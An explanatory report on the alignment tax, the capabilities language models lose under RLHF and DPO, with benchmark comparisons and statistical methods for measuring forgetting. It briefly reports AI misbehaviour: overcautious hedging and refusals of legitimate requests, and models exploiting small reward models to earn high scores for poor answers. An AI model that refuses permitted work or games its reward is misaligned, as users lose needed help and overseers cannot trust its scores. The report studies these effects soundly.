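# Measuring the capabilities that language models lose when they are tuned toward human preferences

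## What is preference tuning, and why might it cost a model some of its abilities?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict text, and in later stages it learns to behave as an assistant. Preference tuning is the part of this later training that relies on judgements about which of two answers is better. It makes models much more useful to most people, but it can also make them worse at things they did well before, such as translating a sentence or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax.

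### From text prediction to preferences

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) to make the token that actually came next more likely. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, outputs his name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

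Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method on which most later ones are based. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts, using the same next-token method as in its original training. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, was trained on these rankings to give any answer to a prompt a single score, higher for answers that people would prefer. In the last step, the fine-tuned model generated answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights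 to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For the largest model, it took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for the original training on text prediction.

Lambert explains that imitation fine-tuning trains a model to match a given text token by token, while preference training (RLHF) uses grades for whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. These grades are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

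Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a newer method that looks similar to preference tuning but doesn't rely on human preferences. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Modern recipes use both methods. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed checkable problems and preference rewards in one run. If such a model scores lower than its base on some test, any of these steps could be the cause, and much of the recent evidence on the alignment tax has this ambiguity.

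### The objective, and how DPO follows from it

RLHF maximizes the following quantity, here in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer. The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$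 over answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and that without a penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Whether the penalty also protects unrelated abilities has to be tested separately.

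The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. The objective for a single prompt is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

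So the ideal tuned model reweights the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and B's reward is one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the odds of B rise by a factor of $e\approx2.7$, and its probability rises to about 23%. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and A's probability falls to about 0.04%. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

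Direct preference optimization (DPO) reads the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The usual model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. The loss to minimize over a file of human choices is then

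$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which is why it spread quickly among groups with small budgets. But its loss depends only on the gap between the terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower the loss by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) found that more than 96% of the gap in a 4-billion-parameter model came from suppressing rejected answers. Yuan's version of DPO had an extra term that held the likelihood of the preferred answers steady.

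Both methods average over the prompts in the training set, so neither formula covers a skill such as French translation or arithmetic unless some of those prompts involve it.

### Why new training can damage old abilities

Preference tuning can harm abilities that its training data doesn't cover, because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. In the simplest case, a network has a single layer, and its output for an input vector $x$ is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. One training step on a new example $x'$ adds a multiple of it, $c\,x'$, to the weights. This changes the output for an old input $x$ by $c\,(x'\cdot x)$, even though the step did not train on $x$. The output is unchanged only if the two inputs are perpendicular. For small steps, large networks approximately follow the same rule, with gradients in place of inputs.

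Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this can be. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single pass through the new problems, the network no longer answered the old ones properly. It got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Changing the network's size or learning speed did not fix the problem. The interference was this severe only when the network learned the problems in sequence rather than all together. This effect is now called catastrophic forgetting. It is less clear how far it applies to language models, because the 1989 network, unlike a language model being tuned, had no earlier training. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that broad earlier training in a well-structured domain reduces the interference.

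Training a model on one prompt also changes its answers to others. This overlap lets the model generalize by improving its answers to similar prompts, but it can also make other answers worse. A lookup table would avoid such forgetting, since adding an entry leaves the old ones unchanged, but it could not generalize. Researchers call this the conflict between stability and plasticity. Any remedy for the alignment tax must deal with this conflict, because the model has to change to learn human preferences.

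Negative transfer is related to forgetting. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, use the term for cases where data or knowledge from one domain makes learning in another worse. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) defines it relative to a particular algorithm, so transfer is negative when that algorithm does worse on the target task with the extra data than without it. Forgetting happens when later training damages what a model learned earlier, but negative transfer can occur even when a model learns both tasks at once, if they push the shared weights in different directions. Mixing old data into preference tuning addresses the order of training, but the tasks may still conflict.

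*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) turns the intuition about overlap into a definition. It assumes that a model represents concepts as linear directions in its internal space, and defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the "safety direction" onto the subspace that carries a capability. If the safety direction is perpendicular to that subspace, the tax rate is zero, so making the model safer does not reduce the capability. The theory depends entirely on the assumption of linear directions.

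Some losses may occur without any interference, because tuning rewards the behavior that causes them. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility. A model like that may be able to predict the result and still score badly on a test that requires a direct answer.

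### What people mean by "alignment tax"

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than RLHF on chatbots and originally had a much broader meaning. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. The EA Forum defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one, and its references go back to a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky about added development time. Under this definition, a six-month delay is a tax even if the finished model loses no abilities.

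Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the term "alignment tax" to measurements on language models. To test the worry that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models", they ran the same benchmarks with and without their intervention, which was a long prompt of example conversations plus a way of training the prompt's effect into the weights. The first measurements of alignment taxes therefore did not involve human preference data. Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for the drops they saw on public benchmarks after RLHF. The drops concerned them because people who need a capability will choose an unaligned model if alignment weakens that capability, so a technique with a high alignment tax may not be adopted.

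Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in some capability from the pretrained model to the aligned one. A development tax is the money and labour spent on alignment, which Leike put very roughly at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3. Refusals of legitimate requests count as a performance tax, though standard benchmarks rarely measure them. Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs at the time of use to match the pretrained model's score. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (Leike gives 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the extra computing there is 30%.)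 Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

Papers still define the term differently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures a "safety tax" by lost capability and by how complicated a technique is to implement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "alignment tax" only for abilities that tuning has suppressed and a better prompt can recover, and "catastrophic forgetting" for abilities that tuning has erased. Choosing between those terms requires knowing whether an ability was suppressed or erased, which is hard to establish empirically. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) object that the usual focus on accuracy leaves out calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. From here on, this report uses "alignment tax" to mean capability lost in training, including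 calibration, whether or not a prompt can recover it. The definition excludes financial costs and delays.

The tax may be negative, meaning that alignment improves a model's performance. Askell and colleagues titled their section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because their larger models wrote better code with the prompt than without it. Leike thought the tax was clearly negative for everyday usability, since people preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, lists a September 2024 essay that argues for seeking out techniques with a negative tax because developers will adopt them out of self-interest.

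Critics on the forum had two good replies. The first was that usefulness and alignment overlap so much in a chatbot that a gain in one is little evidence about the other. A real tax, they argued, would show up as a base model that, with a lucky prompt, occasionally displays a competence its tuned version never reaches. The second was that if the raters had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the resulting model would probably have been at least as capable, so the tax measured against that model would be zero or positive. Both sides can be right, because one compares the tuned model with its own base and the other compares it with the best unaligned model that the same effort could have built. Usually, nobody has trained that second model. When the test and the earlier checkpoint are fixed, the sign of the tax is an empirical result, and it can differ between tasks for the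 same model.

### Which earlier model?

The measured loss depends on which checkpoint the finished model is compared with. Suppose a base model scores 60 on some test, 52 after supervised fine-tuning and 57 after preference tuning. The finished model scores 3 points below the base model, but preference tuning raised the score by 5, so the loss came entirely from supervised fine-tuning. If the scores were instead 40, 60 and 55, the finished model would beat its base by 15 points even though preference tuning lowered the score by 5. Someone choosing between the base model and the finished one needs the comparison with the base model, while someone trying to improve DPO needs the comparison with the fine-tuned model.

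The model used as the baseline for the alignment tax can differ from the reference model in the KL penalty. In InstructGPT, the penalty measured drift from the SFT model, but Ouyang and colleagues reported regressions relative to GPT-3. Even an infinitely strong penalty would only have reproduced the SFT model, without restoring any abilities lost during SFT.

Published studies measure the loss from different starting points and don't always point this out. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the aligned model's, which combines the effects of every stage after pretraining. Yuan measures from the SFT checkpoint and finds a 30-point drop in sorting queries about financial filings into five labels. The fine-tuning data included examples of those labels, so some of what DPO damaged may have been a skill the model had just learned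 from a few hundred examples. Compared with the untuned model, the same run might show a gain. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "base" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, so its measure of loss excludes any ability they lost in that earlier tuning.

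## What did the first measurements find, and do larger models lose less?

The earliest studies of the alignment tax disagreed about whether larger models lose less. In March 2022, OpenAI reported that RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at reading and translation, and that the largest model lost the most. A month later, Anthropic reported that RLHF hurt only its small models and improved its large ones.

### A prompt in place of training

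Askell and colleagues made the first measurement in 2021, on seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A model given this text first tends to continue in the same way.

The prompt uses up part of the limited text a model can read at once. Context distillation, their way of training its effect into the weights, avoids this by minimizing

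$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big]$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The new model learns to predict, without the prompt, what the original would predict after reading it. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect, which the researchers illustrated with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not start by expecting 64, though it picks up the counting if the sequence continues.

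On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models better. The researchers presumed that it confused the smaller models. On Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation both lowered accuracy slightly, and model size made no clear difference. Changing the layout of the Lambada questions affected the scores much more than the prompt did. So the first sign that larger models lose less came only from programming tests, and from a very mild intervention. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce capabilities.

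### Large losses in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 before and after RLHF at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The table gives the largest model's scores out of 100 with a few-shot prompt, which contains several solved examples. The PPO column shows results after reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores alone. For the version it named InstructGPT, OpenAI also trained on some of GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the losses.

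| Test | Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | Change, GPT-3 to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer a question from a passage | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | −17.8 |
| DROP | Answer by counting or comparing facts in a passage | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | −7.5 |
| French to English | Translate a sentence | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −13.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a scene | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 |
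| RTE | Decide whether a conclusion follows from a passage | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | +9.7 |

SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the correct reply to those is "Not in background." A typical DROP passage lists the share of a city's population in each age group, and the question asks which group was the second largest. Both tests use the F1 score, which combines the fraction of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the fraction of the reference answer's words that the model produced. The translation score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. HellaSwag and RTE scores are the percentage of correct choices.

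The gain on RTE is not very reliable, because the test has only 277 questions and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 started out with a lower score than the 6-billion-parameter model. PPO raised the larger model's score by 9.7 points and lowered the smaller model's by the same amount.

On SQuADv2, the score drops 4 points in the SFT column and another 14 in the PPO column. The difference between the two columns is only a rough estimate of what reinforcement learning did, because PPO didn't start from the model in the SFT column. The SFT model had gone through the example answers 16 times. PPO started from a model that had gone through them only twice, with 10% of its training data drawn from GPT-3's original training text, and the paper gives no benchmark scores for that model.

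How the loss splits between SFT and PPO also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included solved examples, SFT did not lower the DROP score. With a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and to 13.1 after PPO, so about four fifths of the loss came with SFT. Testing only one kind of prompt could therefore mislead someone about which stage causes the loss.

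Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the regressions were especially large with few-shot prompts. But in their results for the 175-billion-parameter model, scores on all four tests that they singled out as regressions fell more without examples in the prompt than with them. The SQuADv2 score, for instance, fell by 20.6 points without examples and by 17.8 with them.

### Gains and null results

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version of RLHF, again on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the worse reply. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and started reinforcement learning from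 context-distilled models.

Bai and colleagues compared their tuned models with the base models on seven tests: HellaSwag, Lambada, two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), OpenBookQA (also science), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and TriviaQA. The small models lost ability on a wide range of tests, which the paper called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their base versions with zero-shot prompts and about the same with few-shot prompts. The exception was TriviaQA, where even the large models didn't gain.

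RLHF also made small models worse at programming and large models better. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF, whose data contained almost no code. They then measured the models on HumanEval, where a program runs each answer against tests. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so a single sampling setting might have favoured one version. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they tried ten settings and kept the best for each version. The RLHF version still scored higher, with either one attempt at each problem or a hundred.

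The choice of baseline accounts for much of this gain. With a couple of code examples in its prompt, the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model. So RLHF made the model easier to use but improved its programming no more than a short prompt could. When prompts contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the versions they started from.

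DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow did not differ significantly from its baseline on MMLU's 14,041 questions, and it did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), who describe the model in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Raters chose between replies and judged whether the model had broken specific rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice.

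Three features of the design made a loss less likely to appear. The baseline was Chinchilla with a dialogue prompt, so any harm from the prompt would lower both models' scores. The researchers rewrote the test questions as turns in a conversation because they expected ordinary test prompts to be very different from the tuned model's training data. They trained only the top 16 of the network's 80 layers, which limited how much the model could change.

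Sparrow did get worse on BBQ, which Glaese and colleagues used to measure social bias. The test asks questions about people from different groups. Some questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the right reply is "I don't know." On these ambiguous questions, accuracy fell from 87% for the prompted baseline to 65% after reinforcement learning, mainly because the model said "I don't know" less often. The researchers reported this as a finding about bias, not as an alignment tax, but a user who relies on the model to say when a text is unclear would probably see it as a lost ability.

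OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams rose or fell by several points, though some of that is probably chance, since three changed answers on a 60-question exam shift the score by five points. The average doesn't show any real losses on some exams that were offset by gains on others. The report also found that GPT-4's calibration got worse after RLHF.

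### Why the results disagree

Model size can't fully explain the difference, because InstructGPT's largest model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's and still lost a great deal of capability when it was tuned without extra training on pretraining data.

The difference in tests is a better explanation. HellaSwag is the only general ability test that Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both ran. The 175-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on it, and Anthropic's large models gained a little, so the two studies' results differ only slightly there. InstructGPT's large losses were in translation and in answering questions about a passage, which Bai and colleagues didn't test.

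The form of the answer also seems to matter. Ouyang and colleagues had the model write its answer on some tests, and on others they compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options. With few-shot prompts, the 175-billion-parameter model lost between 7 and 18 points on each of the five tests with written answers, excluding summarization. On the three tests with fixed options, it lost 3 points on one, stayed level on another and gained 10 on the third. The pattern is weaker in the smaller models. The 6-billion-parameter model, for example, lost at least 5 points on two of the three fixed-option tests.

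The studies that found little or no loss relied mostly on multiple-choice tests. These included all of Sparrow's tests for an alignment tax, the GPT-4 comparison, and five of Anthropic's seven tests. Anthropic's other two, TriviaQA and Lambada, have no list of answers to choose from, but only TriviaQA was an exception to the finding, so the match between format and loss is imperfect. Sparrow's drop on BBQ also came from a test where it had to write its answers.

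A test with written answers may catch real losses that multiple choice misses, but it may also penalize a change of style. Suppose the reference answer to the DROP question about age groups is "25 to 44", and the model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The answer is right. It contains all three words of the reference, but only 3 of its 12 words match, so if every word counts its F1 score is

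$$\frac{2\times 0.25\times 1}{0.25+1}=0.4$$

A base model that copies the terse style of the solved examples would score 1. Bai and colleagues noted the same danger. RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, they wrote, so the tuned model may rarely produce any valid response on a rigidly formatted test. Style is a less convincing explanation for HellaSwag, because the model writes nothing on that test.

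A reluctance to say "I don't know" could also have lowered InstructGPT's scores, as it did for Sparrow on BBQ. On SQuADv2 and QuAC, another reading test, a model gets credit for recognizing that a passage lacks the answer, and the largest model lost 9 points on QuAC. But the TruthfulQA results count against this explanation. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the PPO models tended to hold back rather than state something false. The paper doesn't give separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which would settle the matter.

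The presence of an SFT stage explains less. OpenAI used one and Anthropic did not, but the SFT column suggests a loss of only 4 or 5 points on SQuADv2, translation and HellaSwag, which leaves most of the drop on SQuADv2 and translation unexplained. Sparrow also went through SFT and showed no loss on MMLU, although most of its layers were frozen.

OpenAI's training data probably did little to preserve the affected skills. About 57% of the prompts used to train the reward model were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while 2.6% were questions about a supplied text and 1.9% were requests to extract information from one. More than 96% of the data was in English. The reward model therefore had few examples from which to learn to favour an accurate translation or a three-word answer.

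Anthropic penalized drift less than OpenAI did, so a stronger penalty does not explain what protected Anthropic's models. The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, was 0.001 at Anthropic and 0.02 at OpenAI. These values can be roughly compared because both reward models express preferences as log odds. The divergence in Anthropic's runs was typically below 100, which made the penalty less than 0.1 points of reward. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

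The reward model's size may have played a part. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three model sizes because larger reward models were unstable in training. Bai and colleagues found that small reward models are easier to exploit. The model in training eventually earns high scores for answers that a larger reward model rates poorly. A 175-billion-parameter model trained against a much smaller reward model might therefore change more in ways that don't improve its answers. However, Ouyang and colleagues reported that in early experiments 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong models at a range of learning rates.

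### Does a larger model lose less?

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant give opposite answers to this question. These are the few-shot changes from GPT-3 to the PPO model, in points, at each of OpenAI's three sizes:

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

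The largest model lost the most on all four tests, and the middle one lost the least. This is only partly because larger models start from higher scores and have more to lose. The 175-billion-parameter model also lost a larger share of its original score on SQuADv2, at 26% compared with 18% and 16% for the smaller two, and in translation, at 33% compared with 31% and 16%. After PPO, it translated French worse than both the tuned 6-billion-parameter model and the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter model.

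Neither study isolates the effect of model size. Ouyang and colleagues used different learning rates for different sizes, and for the largest model they had the resources to try only two in the PPO stage. Bai and colleagues noted that Anthropic collected almost all its preference data from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small model's replies were unlike those the reward model had learned to judge. Their small models were also harder to train stably, and they left out a 3-billion-parameter code model because it was so unstable. The severe losses in small models may partly result from training them on data collected from a large one.

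The test format exaggerated the trend too. Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in their multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They warned that this makes some of the sudden improvements with size in their plots arguably misleading.

Bai and colleagues expected their result partly because *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) had found that larger pretrained networks forget less when they learn new tasks. In larger networks, the internal representations of different classes were closer to perpendicular. A plausible explanation is that these representations overlap less and so interfere less with each other. But the evidence came mainly from image classifiers learning one set of categories after another. Preference tuning changes how a model answers almost every prompt, so the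 old and new behaviour may be harder to keep separate.

Later studies of language models disagree on whether larger models lose less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2025) counted the individual questions that models got right before further training and wrong afterward, and found less forgetting in larger models. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested a broader range of abilities and behaviours, found no consistent effect of model size.

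Luo, Yang and colleagues found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023). They trained models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks, and the larger models forgot more. They suggested that this was because the larger models had started from higher scores. The training did not use human preferences, so the result is more relevant to the SFT stage than to RLHF.

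Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers express the loss. Suppose a small model falls from 30% to 27% on a test with four options, and a large one falls from 80% to 74%. The large model has lost twice as many points. But guessing would score 25%, so the small model has lost three of the five points it had above chance, and the large one only six of 55. A model that starts at chance has no points above chance to lose on that test, however much the training damages it.

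The evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger models lose less. Size probably helps in some settings, but InstructGPT shows that a very large model can still lose a third of its translation score when training neglects that skill. Bai and colleagues cautioned that alignment research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. That caution applies to much later work on the alignment tax, because many of the controlled experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

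## How can a real loss be told apart from noise, guessing and prompt format?

A change in average accuracy is a poor measure of what a model has lost. The average can stay level when gains on some questions offset losses on others, as may have happened with GPT-4's exam scores. It can also fall by chance or because of a strict scoring rule, even if the model is as capable as before. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports a case where the average understated the loss. After the small open model Qwen-2-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%. But about 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right.

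### Counting questions one by one

A model that forgets one US president and learns another has the same average as before but has still lost something. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore track each question separately. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before tuning and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the same for the tuned model. Over $N$ questions, forgetting and backward transfer are

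$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i(1-b_i),\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(1-a_i)\,b_i$$

$F$ is the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong, and $BT$ is the share whose answers went from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by $BT-F$.

Lucky guesses inflate both numbers on multiple-choice tests. Two models that answered two-option questions by flipping coins would show 25% forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this with two assumptions: a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of the $k$ options at random, and its guesses before and after tuning are independent. If accuracy is $p$ before tuning and $q$ afterward, there is on average one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones, so lucky guesses make up $(1-p)/(k-1)$ of the answers before tuning. Multiplying by the share of wrong answers after tuning gives the forgetting expected from luck, and the same reasoning gives the backward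 transfer:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-p}{k-1}\,(1-q),\qquad BT_{\text{chance}}=(1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{k-1}$$

The corrected values are $F-F_{\text{chance}}$ and $BT-BT_{\text{chance}}$, with negative results set to zero. A model also can't forget more than it knew, so there is a ceiling on forgetting:

$$F_{\max}=\frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%:

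| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Wrong before tuning | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Here $F$ is 16% and $BT$ is 6%. Chance accounts for $(0.2/3)\times0.3$, or 2 points, of each, which leaves 14% and 4%. The ceiling is $(4\times0.8-1)/3$, or 73.3%, so the model lost about a fifth of what it could have lost. The two chance terms are always equal, so the correction leaves the net loss of 10 points unchanged. (Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with the same two accuracies and a raw $F$ of 10%. They give the corrected value as about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.)

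The correction is probably too small. It multiplies rates for the whole test, which assumes that not knowing an answer before tuning is independent of getting the question wrong afterward. In practice, these will mostly be the same questions. Suppose tuning changes nothing, and the model scores 80% both times. Under the same guessing assumption, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. A guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34$, so 5% of all questions go from right to wrong by luck. The formula removes only 1.3 points of this, leaving 3.7% of questions wrongly counted as forgotten.

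### How large a difference can chance produce?

The 1,000 questions are a sample of all the questions a test could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different result. Each question changes the score by −1, 0 or +1, so the standard error of the net change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F+BT-(BT-F)^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.22-0.01}{1000}}\approx 1.4\ \text{points}$$

This calculation pairs the two models' answers to the same question. Someone who had only the two average scores would have to treat them as independent and would get

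$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx 1.9\ \text{points}$$

The 95% interval for the loss is 10 points plus or minus 2.8 when the two models' results are paired by question, and plus or minus 3.8 when they aren't. Pairing narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends pairing wherever possible, but pairing requires the answers to individual questions, which many papers don't publish.

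McNemar's test applies the same idea by counting only the questions where the model's answer changed between right and wrong, then checking whether significantly more changed in one direction than the other. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) used it on a 7-billion-parameter model after repeated fine-tuning on short textbook answers. A score based on characters shared with the reference answers rose from 0.29 to 0.51, and in pairwise judging one later version beat an earlier one 69% of the time. Yet multiple-choice accuracy in the model's own subject fell by 2.4 to 3.8 points in every run longer than one pass through the data, with p-values from 0.0012 to 0.039. The weakest of these results might not remain significant after correcting for testing several runs, but all of them show a drop.

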